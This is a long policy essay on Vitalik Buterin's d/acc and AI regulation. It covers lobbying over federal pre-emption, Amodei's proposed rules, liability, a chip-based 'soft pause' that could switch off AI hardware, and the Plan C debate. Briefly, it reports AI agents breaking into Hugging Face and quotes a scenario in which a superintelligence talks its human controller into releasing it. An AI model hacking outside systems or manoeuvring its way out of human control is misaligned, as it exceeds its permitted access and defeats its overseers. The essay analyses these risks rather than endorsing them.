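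Much of the money has gone into pre-emption, the passing of a federal law that overrides state laws. An offshoot called Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", which Gizmodo expected to override some of the stricter state rules. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) likewise describes its purpose as federal rather than state regulation. The campaigners complain that companies can't cope with fifty different sets of rules, an argument that doesn't depend on whether defensive technologies such as air filters exist.

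Pre-emption doesn't have to mean less regulation, because a strict federal law could replace weak state ones. Leading the Future has accepted some AI regulation, but it spent heavily against a legislator who wanted more. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that the group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had pushed for a tougher version of the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. That was about a third of the $24 million the group had spent on primary elections by the end of June. Before signing the law, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but still opposed Bores, who lost his primary for Congress.

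Its main rival, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the same date, including $20 million from Anthropic that it could use only to educate the public. The rivals have some common ground. Public First Action has fought efforts to override state laws, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that pre-empting those laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

The federal government has asked for less regulation than that. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began with measures to protect children, but it also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, a passage quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary, lists overriding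 state AI laws among the framework's aims.

In *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future welcomed the framework for addressing "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones". This is close to the opposite of a d/acc argument. Buterin wants people to build defences because he thinks the danger is real, but someone who considers a danger imaginary doesn't need to offer a defence against it.

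### When defence comes with rules

Some defences need regulation to work. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. If only nine in ten companies do this, a terrorist can order from the tenth. Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their competitors skip. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that the United States had a national policy on screening by late November 2026.

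Buterin suggested another such rule in 2025. If an AI hacked into someone's equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, the owner would share the legal liability. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines in advance. The rule could be harsh on a small clinic that couldn't afford good security, but it would make defence a legal responsibility instead of a substitute for law.

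By December 2026, leading AI companies were asking for legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a federal framework, calls for "more than voluntary commitments" to deal with the most severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes human control. The company's request is in tension with its president's donations to Leading the Future, although he made those personally.

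OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, warned that those laws could end before a federal system is ready to replace them. Congress can cancel state laws in a single sentence, but a federal agency may need years to work out how to test for dangers such as loss of control. If Congress cancelled the state laws at the same time as it created the federal system, the proposal could reduce regulation until that system was working, even though it is meant to increase it.

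Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. In an essay published on 30 November, he argued that the technology itself can provide the best protection against AI that people build carelessly or use to do harm, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Andreessen had made almost the same claim in 2023 and concluded that new laws were unnecessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used it to introduce five principles for new laws:

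1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Independent testers would examine the most advanced models, and the government could block any that were unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
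5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Several of these would slow frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei still rejects a full pause, because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says companies would remain liable for harm they cause even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption.

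Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But it planned to try waiting only 14 days before using a new model in research on future ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. His proposal may still be sincere, because a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, while a law would make them wait too. But the short wait is a reason to judge the company by what it does before any law passes.

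Amodei's proposal had critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Congress had passed little on AI by then, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January, and their leaders had called for legislation.

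### Comparing the documents

| Author or campaign | Uses the term d/acc? | Defence and regulation | Supports anything that would slow frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen (2023) | No, it didn't exist yet | Defence in place of new laws | No |
| Zuckerberg's open letter (2024) | No | Defence through publishing models | No |
| Opponents of SB 1047 (2024) | Not in their main objections | Objected on other grounds | Not this bill, though their wider views varied |
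| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025 and 2026) | No known use | Defence in place of limits on access, with rules on disclosure | Slightly, since they tolerate testing before release and chip controls |
| Leading the Future (2025 and 2026) | Not in its launch statement | No defence at launch; later supported a weakened state law | No known measure |
| White House framework (2026) | No known use | Fewer state rules and no new federal rulemaking body | No known measure |
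| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | No known use | Federal rules for severe risks | Possibly, depending on the details |
| Amodei (2026) | No known use | Defence in addition to binding rules | Yes |
| Buterin (2025) | Yes | Defence in addition to legal liability | Yes, a soft pause if liability isn't enough |

Buterin is the only person in the table known to use the label, and he supports a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% or more in an emergency. The investors and campaigners who oppose regulation don't appear to need d/acc to make their case. Clifford used a version of the label as an investor, but he presented defensive technology as worthwhile whatever people believed about regulation.

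This is evidence against the claim that "build defences instead" is used to argue against AI regulation. It isn't conclusive, because nine authors and campaigns are a small sample, and lobbyists may tell legislators things in private that they would never put in a launch statement. A lobbyist's briefing that cited Buterin against a safety bill would be good evidence for the claim. But it is up to the critics to support their claim, and the most prominent public campaign against regulation gives them little evidence.

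Andreessen used defence as a reason to reject new laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it as a reason to reject limits on who can have powerful AI. Both arguments could persuade people whether or not anyone calls them d/acc. They become worrying when a government uses them to reject restrictions and then doesn't fund the defences. Voters can check for this without guessing at motives by comparing a legislator's votes on AI safety bills with their votes on money for hospital cybersecurity or pandemic monitoring.

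## How do proponents separate d/acc from unconditional techno-optimism?

Campaigners against AI regulation may have no use for d/acc, but a company could still adopt it if doing so required no sacrifice. Buterin tried to explain what sacrifices it would require in a January 2025 essay, published about a year after his first. He wrote that the most compelling argument against the original essay had come from people in AI safety who worried about short timelines. As he described it, if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, building defences isn't enough, and people also need regulations that "may make powerful people upset".

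In a later essay, Vitalik Buterin conceded that his first had offered only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He asked which regulations he would support in the "least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and there might be five years left. He didn't claim to know that we live in that world, and wrote elsewhere in the essay that superintelligence could take five years or fifty. His proposals for restricting AI all depend on that scenario being real. An unconditional techno-optimist wouldn't need to consider it, because they would favor faster progress on any timetable.

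### Taking d/acc apart

Buterin explains his position by describing what remains when someone gives up defence, decentralization or acceleration.

Dropping defence from d/acc leaves the decentralized e/acc that he criticizes. He concedes that this might stop one faction from ruling the world. But where attacking is easier than defending, he thinks that if a catastrophe doesn't come first, someone may offer people protection and then never give up power. Decentralizing power would therefore not be enough to keep it decentralized. It also wouldn't help if AIs as a group pushed humans aside, which could happen without a human dictator.

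Giving up decentralization may lead to total surveillance. Buterin quotes a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He objects that the people at the centre often cause the danger. In his Covid example, government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive rules provoked a political backlash. The claim about research is still unproven, and governments also sped up the vaccines by paying for them in advance. The example shows that central authorities make serious mistakes, but not that a decentralized response would have done better.

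Giving up acceleration means trying to slow technology in general or shrink the economy. Buterin objects to the harm caused by delay, and also thinks a slowdown is unstable except under a totalitarian government, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has sometimes worked, as with European food standards and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but says such strategies "cannot work forever".

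Andreessen could agree with the last two objections, since he also dislikes central control and delay. Only the objection to decentralized e/acc separates d/acc from his view, so how much the two differ depends on what "defensive" rules out.

Buterin illustrates success with a new virus in 2042. Scientists sequence it within a day, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most rely on filtered air. About 60% wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months. The story is a good argument for acceleration, because a general slowdown might have prevented anyone from inventing the tester. But nobody in it has to give up a dangerous technology, so it doesn't settle how d/acc differs from unconditional techno-optimism.

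### Tools rather than agents

For AI, Buterin wants people to build tools rather than highly autonomous agents, which pursue goals for long periods without supervision. He calls the tools "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant piloted robots of Japanese science fiction, and contrasts them with new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life. An autonomous agent might cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted, whereas a tool that regularly responds to its user would cause one only if the user wanted it.

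Vitalik Buterin proposes a path with three stages, which he says is far from original. People would build AI as tools today. Virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and sensors that read electrical signals from muscles would then connect people more closely with those tools. Eventually, superintelligence would tightly combine humans and machines, so nobody would have to choose between having it and staying in control.

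Taken seriously, this would rule out some of the most valuable products that frontier companies hope to sell. But the line between a tool and an agent is hard to draw. If a programmer asks an AI to repair some software and it works alone for eight hours, it has responded to the programmer's intent once and then acted by itself. Buterin doesn't specify how often a tool must check with its user, so a company could call almost any agent a tool as long as a human gives the first instruction.

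Competition is a bigger problem. In a 2023 passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin himself argued that societies that give humans a secondary role would outperform those that insist on human control. He compared a superintelligent machine under human orders to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and thought the adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. If he is right, companies that keep humans closely involved will lose to companies that don't, and a mere preference for tools won't last.

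Nielsen found the argument plausible but too broad. Chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet humans still hold the world championship. The counterexample is fair, but it partly supports the case for rules, because the championship doesn't admit computers.

The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* gives a similar reason for doubting that a shared culture could keep people in 2200 building only what fits d/acc's principles. Buterin's two policy proposals partly avoid this problem because they would bind even people who had never heard of d/acc.

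### Who should pay for the damage?

Buterin had two complaints about ordinary regulation when he made these proposals. He argued that lawmakers fit rules too closely to current technology. SB 1047's $100 million threshold, for example, would have missed DeepSeek v3, a leading model that he reports cost only $6 million to train. He also objected that governments exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

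His first proposal is legal liability, which lets people sue whoever caused them harm. It deals with the first complaint, because lawmakers don't have to predict which kind of model will be dangerous. He considers four groups who might have to pay:

- Users decide exactly how an AI is used, so Buterin thinks liability gives them the best incentives. A user who might have to pay for an accident will want a tool that stays under control. He also thinks this gives companies less reason to spy on customers or shut out whole countries. Many users are too poor to pay for a disaster, or anonymous. He replies that an AI company's average customer isn't too small to sue, so the company would still want to sell something safe.
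- Deployers, who run an AI as a service for others, usually have more money and a lot of influence over how safe it is. An open-weight model may have no deployer. Buterin thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed.
- Developers also have money, and they can change the model itself. But someone else can retrain an open model to do what its developer tried to prevent. Buterin calls the need for that extra step a "speed-bump".
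- Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which Buterin likes because it would spread defence so widely. It could produce odd results. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had used its computers to cause a catastrophe, the victim of the break-in would have been partly liable.

He describes the general principle as a "tax" on control. People may build things whether or not they control them, but anyone who keeps control must use about 20% of it for society's purposes. This suits his dislike of concentrated power, because it attaches an obligation to the power a company keeps. But a company could avoid the tax by publishing its model, and then nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

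Buterin admits that liability does nothing about militaries and others who are above the law. It also works badly for very large disasters, a problem he doesn't discuss. In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion could make $20 billion by releasing an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The average harm is $100 billion, five times the profit. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its average liability is only $5 billion, and releasing the agent still looks profitable. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance or penalties for near misses might help, but liability alone is better at preventing ordinary accidents than the catastrophe Buterin fears most.

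### How the soft pause would work

His second proposal is the soft pause, an ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years. Governments could start by making owners register their AI hardware and by checking where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced design:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware.
2. Once a week, each of three major international bodies issues a digital signature, a code that only that body can produce. At least one of the three has no military ties.
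3. The secure chip checks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the hardware can run for another week.
4. If any of the bodies refuses to sign, industrial AI hardware stops everywhere.

The three signatures don't identify any particular machine, so the same set unlocks all of them, and the bodies can't keep one country's data centres running while they switch off another's. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would stop anyone from passing them secretly to a favoured army. Buterin thinks exemptions could weaken a legal shutdown order much more easily, so this design addresses his complaint about militaries better than liability does.

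Buterin also differs from people who want only their own side to have powerful AI. Export controls on chips rest on the idea that only one side can be trusted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this strategy could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and he would rather limit everyone equally.

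Because the design is all-or-nothing, a hospital that relies on AI in a data centre would lose it at the same time as a company training a dangerous model. People looking for software flaws to fix would also lose most of their AI, although Buterin expects AI to help build defences quickly.

The scheme leaves out consumer hardware because Buterin doesn't want spy chips or kill switches in laptops, or harsh measures against small countries. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would also discourage governments from extending the scheme to personal computers. But the exemption gets more dangerous with time, because he estimates that laptops will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. He therefore calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" that allow time to build defences.

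### How much time would it buy?

If computing power grows fivefold a year, a 90% cut undoes about 1.4 years of growth, because that is how long it takes to grow tenfold (log 10 ÷ log 5). A 99% cut undoes about 2.9 years. The fivefold rate is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Growth undone by a 90% cut | Growth undone by a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
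| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

Fivefold growth may well be too fast for the years ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that companies could once develop a frontier model by renting a small amount of computing power, but now have to build large data centres and expand chip factories, which takes longer. The argument is about growth in the computing power used for new frontier models rather than in the world's total, but slow construction would limit both. If growth does slow, the same cut would set the world back further.

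These years count only hardware growth, and researchers could keep finding better algorithms during the pause. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year (another invented rate), then after two years the 10% of computing power left by the smaller cut would do 90% as much as the world's hardware did before the pause. After a 99% cut, the other end of Buterin's range, the remaining hardware would do only 9% as much.

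The pause also wouldn't destroy any hardware. If factories kept increasing the supply fivefold each year for two years, there would be 25 times as much when the bodies signed again. Within a week, AI companies could go from a small fraction of their old computing power to far more than they had before the pause. A pause on running chips would need some limit on making them, or a gradual restart, to avoid that jump.

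Buterin's case for the pause depends less on its length than on how people would use it. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That seems very optimistic, but the pause could be useful even if he is wrong by a factor of ten. A nine-year encryption upgrade would fit into a two-year pause if people worked four and a half times as fast. He also thinks a cut in computing power of this size could decide whether humans win a fast-moving fight with a runaway AI.

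### Can a conditional brake bind anyone?

In the essay, Buterin says he would support *building* the soft pause only if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. People would then *use* it only after "warning signs" that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophe.

Until both conditions hold, the pause doesn't require anyone to refuse or delay anything, so it doesn't bind AI developers today. Buterin counts this in its favour, since the ability to pause would by itself do developers little harm. A critic could reply that an AI company might be happy to endorse the pause for the same reason.

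A conditional rule can still bind people. Some stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage, and traders can't avoid the halt by arguing that a particular crash is harmless. The soft pause has no such number, and the essay gives no other way to settle whether the Hugging Face break-in was a warning sign. Supporters could say it was because AI agents had attacked an outside company, while opponents could reply that the damage was far from catastrophic.

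Buterin is much clearer about who could stop the machines. Any one of the three bodies could start a pause by refusing to sign, while all three would have to agree to end it. If each independently had a 20% chance of refusing after a particular warning, the chance of a pause would be about 49%. This makes a pause easier to start than under a treaty that needs everyone's consent. But one stubborn or corrupt body could keep most of the world's AI off for more than two years.

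The larger weakness is probably waiting for proof that liability has failed before building the brake, because the brake would then likely come after the danger. Hardware sold before the rule took effect wouldn't contain the secure chip, so a refusal to sign wouldn't stop it. With fivefold annual growth, and assuming the old machines stayed in use, new machines would make up 90% of the total after about 1.4 years and 99% after 2.9 years. If governments first needed two years to agree on the scheme and start production, the brake would cover 90% of machines after about three and a half years. That might be soon enough if superintelligence is five or six years away, but it would be too late if it is three years away.

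Buterin later dropped the first condition, at least in public. In December 2025 he argued that policymakers and engineers should concentrate on building a "pause button" (Basu, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*). But he recommended it in place of slowing AI at that time, so he was using the option of a future pause to argue against an immediate slowdown, which is uncomfortably close to what d/acc's critics suspect. By November 2026 he had moved further, and Frances quoted him calling a slowdown in the growth of giant data centres "quite net good". He didn't rely on what he called "doomer arguments", so this time his support for a slowdown didn't depend on a warning sign.

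### What Nielsen and Verdon would restrict

Nielsen, more a sympathetic critic of d/acc than a follower, gives a simpler reason to reject unconditional techno-optimism. He shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down, but he thinks it is a mistake to equate technological progress with human progress, since voting and civil rights were among the biggest improvements in history and neither was an invention in the usual sense. On this view, giving up a harmful technology can itself be progress. His argument doesn't depend on a brake that uses signatures and chips, but he doesn't offer a mechanism for restraining AI either.

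He also criticizes the excuse that a rival will build the same thing anyway, which developers could use to escape even a strict version of d/acc. He writes that anyone who justifies work on AGI by asking what would happen if China built it first has already given up a lot of agency to something superhuman. By this he means large systems, such as competition between countries, that already control much of what people do. His argument undermines the claim that developers are merely responding to facts they can't change, though it doesn't prove that the rival would stop.

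Buterin debated e/acc's best-known advocate, Guillaume Verdon, in March 2026 on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. Verdon is the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account and the founder of Extropic. The podcast listing, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), defines d/acc as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control". This is looser than Buterin's idea, because a company can build anything carefully, while his version is supposed to affect what it builds.

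According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Buterin agrees that concentrated power is dangerous, but he doesn't trust competition to prevent it. Verdon's claim is plausible when many companies can afford to compete. It is less convincing if only a handful can build the data centre that a frontier model requires, because faster progress could then strengthen the companies that already have one.

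Even Verdon may not be an unconditional techno-optimist. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's notes on Verdon's earlier debate with an AI safety advocate, reports that Verdon eventually accepted that some technologies should possibly be banned. The viewer described himself as somewhat closer to e/acc in practice, so he had little reason to invent the concession. But agreeing that some ban could be justified is a small concession, and it doesn't show whether Verdon would accept a limit on AI.

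Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin thought AGI in eight years would be safer than AGI in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but wasn't sure that humanity could choose the eight-year path. His soft pause would provide one or two of those four years if governments had already set it up. The rest would have to come from slower growth in computing power, or from companies choosing not to build something they could have built.

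## Have proponents opposed AI development that fails their own test?

Since 2024 Buterin has taken positions on several real choices, including a safety bill, a round of votes on data centres and a strategy that many people inside AI companies believe in. These are better evidence about the constraint claim than his proposals, because other people stood to gain or lose by them. Some were much easier to take than others, so it matters what he gave up by taking each one and whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

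### SB 1047 and "work on AGI"

SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an early chance for Buterin to take a side, but his views partly supported each. He didn't accept that the bill threatened open-source AI. However, his two complaints about regulation, that it fits current technology too closely and that it exempts militaries, counted against the bill. He published these views in his January 2025 essay, about three months after the veto and too late to affect the outcome.

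No state law can resolve the complaint about militaries, because a state like California can't tell the American armed forces what to build. Anyone who treated the complaint as decisive would have to oppose every state law on AI. Buterin instead used it as a reason to design the soft pause, which was constructive but came too late for a bill that legislators voted on in 2024.

In a February 2026 post on X, he objected to the leading AI companies' goal, calling "work on AGI" a mistaken way to frame the task. Coinspeaker (2026) quotes him as preferring "a positive direction" to "undifferentiated acceleration". This separates him from e/acc. He risked little, though, since Ethereum doesn't build frontier models, and objecting to a phrase isn't the same as asking a particular company to stop.

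In the same post, Buterin said he wanted Ethereum to become an economic layer for AI agents, where bots could pay other bots, put down security deposits and settle disputes without a central intermediary. Five days earlier, Ethereum's account on X had promoted ERC-8004, a technical standard from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Google, Coinbase and others. It describes how AI agents can find and review each other, pay for jobs and verify the work. Such a system may conflict with Buterin's general advice to build tools that respond to people rather than self-sustaining agents, because an agent that can earn and spend money is closer to sustaining itself.

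There is a defensive case for the plan. Agents that put down a deposit can lose it if they cheat, and an open payment system might stop one company from controlling how everybody's agents trade. Buterin also wanted people to run models on their own machines and use cryptographic proofs to check them. But none of this requires a human to stay in charge, and more agents on Ethereum would mean more business for the network he co-founded. He didn't apply a strict version of his own test, which might have hurt Ethereum.

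### Slower data centres

On 8 November 2026, five days after the local votes on data centres, Buterin publicly disagreed with what he called the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement to limit them. According to Frances (2026), he argued that the delay would be short, because what bigger data centres could do in two years would still happen within four, or "probably sooner". He also argued that defenders needed the time, and that science would barely slow because AI is only one of many things that limit research. He added that even if the slowdown proved a mistake, it would be no worse than many other political decisions.

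The first reason depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose nobody added hardware for several years. Today's data centres would match the bigger ones after exactly four years if algorithms improved each year by the same factor as construction would have increased the hardware. If algorithms improved threefold a year, catching up would take about 4.9 years (2 × (1 + log 5 ÷ log 3)) had construction increased hardware fivefold a year, and about 3.3 years had it increased hardware twofold. These rates are invented, but they show that his "four years" could easily be too long or too short. A longer delay would weaken his claim that slowing down has little downside, but it would give defenders more of the time he wants for them.

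Medicine is the clearest example of the third reason. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but researchers running a trial still have to wait to see who falls ill. His position is consistent with his 2023 remark about the "incredibly high" costs of a decade's delay, since he is now discussing a delay of a couple of years for one kind of hardware.

Buterin called his view "a predictable opinion from me", but eleven months earlier he had opposed Senator Sanders's call for a pause on data centres. Sanders called for a national moratorium after the November votes, and this time Buterin was closer to Sanders's position.

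His new position may have annoyed people in his own industry. Some cryptocurrency projects sell computing power for AI, and Frances thought the local bans were a new problem for them. But Buterin had said in September that he was betting about 90% of his net worth on AI favouring crypto's defenders over its attackers, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. A slowdown that gave programmers time to repair their code would help protect that bet. He therefore gave up little by making his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. He also posted after the votes, so he can't have influenced them.

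### What SURA and Plan C ask people to do

Later that month, in a reply to Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA*, Buterin discussed the AI companies that present themselves as careful.

Alexander invented the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for a position he opposes. In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, it makes three demands of people who take alignment seriously:

- Companies should stop building, whether or not they expect their rivals to keep racing.
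- Employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries, such as China, to continue.

Alexander complains that its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Buterin uses the name more narrowly, for employees who resign and publicly explain why. The two were therefore arguing partly about different things, since someone could resign without believing that countries should stop alone.

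Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a worldwide pause. Plan C is what he wants to keep in reserve, and Buterin summarizes it in four steps:

1. The companies that care most about alignment race to widen their lead over the companies that care less.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree to pause among themselves. There may be only one of them by then.
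3. They concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

### Why Alexander wants to keep Plan C

As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Alexander argues that a worldwide pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving comes from Plan C going well. Plan C depends on having people inside the leading companies who take alignment seriously. If all of them quit, there may be nobody left to insist on the pause in step two, and a careless company may win if the careful ones stop. Alexander wants people to campaign for Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and he thinks SURA sacrifices Plan C to help Plan A.

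An invented example shows how resignations could make a pause more likely but a good outcome less likely. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 20% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 90% of the time, while Plan C would work 60% of the time if there is no pause. The overall chance of a good outcome is 66%. If a wave of resignations raised the chance of a pause to 25% but lowered Plan C's chance of working to 50%, the overall chance would fall to 60%.

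The result depends on Plan C having a fairly good chance of working. If that chance started at only 20%, and the resignations cut it by the same proportion, the overall chance of a good outcome would rise slightly, from 34% to 35%.

Alexander gave an excellent version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working, though he admitted that he expects the real one to be much worse. He put the overall chance of catastrophe from AI at 25% and reasoned that an excellent plan would cut that by a little more than half. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible, but he also sees several routes to a 90% chance of disaster, including one in which the companies have a workable method and carry it out badly.

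Mowshowitz agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it. He doubts that a few resignations would hurt it, and he expects moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C. He also rejects the idea that doing something harmful is fine because somebody else would otherwise do it.

### Is racing for good reasons any different?

Buterin answered Alexander partly with Alexander's own ideas. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. He put violence in the second group and honest debate in the first, because the side with the truth can usually find better evidence. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons the ideal of relying on the first group, because a lead in AI gives power to whoever holds it, whether or not they deserve it.

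He also thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and he suspects that in an ordinary conflict both sides have good reason to think they are right. Plan C does badly by this rule because several companies can each decide that they are the careful one, adopt the plan, and end up racing each other.

EconoTimes reports that he worries each company would then see a rival's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. He expects the pressure to stay ahead to encourage secrecy and shrink the group of people the leaders trust. He believes this has already happened among the Bay Area's AI intellectuals, and that they now favour small coalitions where they once favoured large ones.

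Buterin's claim that racing for good reasons and racing for dominance are "functionally" the same is another form of the accusation that good intentions are cover for faster AI. It fits steps one and two of Plan C, up to the pause. Until then, a company following the plan buys the same chips, hires the same engineers and trains the same models as a company that only wants to win. After that, the first company would stop to make its AI safe, while the second would keep going. So Buterin is right about everything an outsider can observe during the race, but he would be wrong about the whole plan if the leaders kept their promise to stop.

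That promise gets harder to keep as the lead becomes more valuable, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Buterin's soft pause would also require nothing of AI companies until late, but it would give the decision to stop to international bodies, while Plan C leaves it to the companies with the most to lose.

Each man could cite the companies' behaviour that autumn to support his view. On 30 November, two days after Buterin's post, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. This is close to the mutual restraint that Alexander wants most. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model suggests that a leading company will sometimes wait without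 being forced to.

But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Congress had passed no new law. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly thought it was no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models, which the companies had built anyway. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" because small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the fixed costs of complying. He was accusing a safety-minded company of using caution as cover to protect its business, which is a different charge from Buterin's.

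### The replies to Buterin

Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies was his second. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but he rejected the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender. Pace (2026) quotes his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask a country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

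Pace answered with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens also arms itself, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Both sets of comparisons differ from the AI race in important ways. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger Ukrainians, but a careful company that wins the AI race could still kill everyone by mistake. Pace's Mexican government is strong enough to stop both groups, while Alexander worries that nobody will stop the other companies. Alexander would choose Plan A anyway if governments could stop them all, and the example doesn't show what a careful company should do if they can't.

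A company also has options between racing and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its own frontier training, and possibly all capabilities research. It would move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if nobody else paused. The company would fall somewhat behind but could rejoin the race, which answers much of Alexander's objection. Irving also thinks a company could start a pause more easily alone, since it could define the terms to suit its own teams.

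He concedes that a conditional pause would require the company to judge whether its rivals were responding, using ambiguous evidence of a kind that companies don't usually act on. Anthropic's six-week delay was a much smaller step, meant to improve security and alignment rather than to see whether rivals would follow.

People who take Buterin's advice could lose a salary and a good deal of company stock. According to EconoTimes, he also offers gentler choices, such as working only on things that benefit society or leaving the field with dignity. Buterin doesn't work for a frontier AI company, so he doesn't face the same loss, though he did have to argue publicly with someone he admires. He made the argument with what he called "medium confidence", and it is too early to know whether anyone will resign because of it.

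### Sympathy for open-weight developers

Safety critics could agree with everything Buterin wrote about Plan C and still think he favours acceleration, because of his position on open-weight models. In the same post he sympathised with the companies in China and elsewhere that publish such models. He finds it hard to take seriously the people who call them "distillation attackers". Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, usually better, model, and the insult implies that these companies are stealing their rivals' progress.

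His reasons are political as well as defensive. He thinks that if a few companies control the best AI, other countries will depend on them for prosperity and protection. According to EconoTimes, he complains that the leading companies' plans for sharing the benefits focus on their own countries and include nothing enforceable for the rest of the world. This position follows from the decentralized part of d/acc, but it makes the differential part harder to satisfy.

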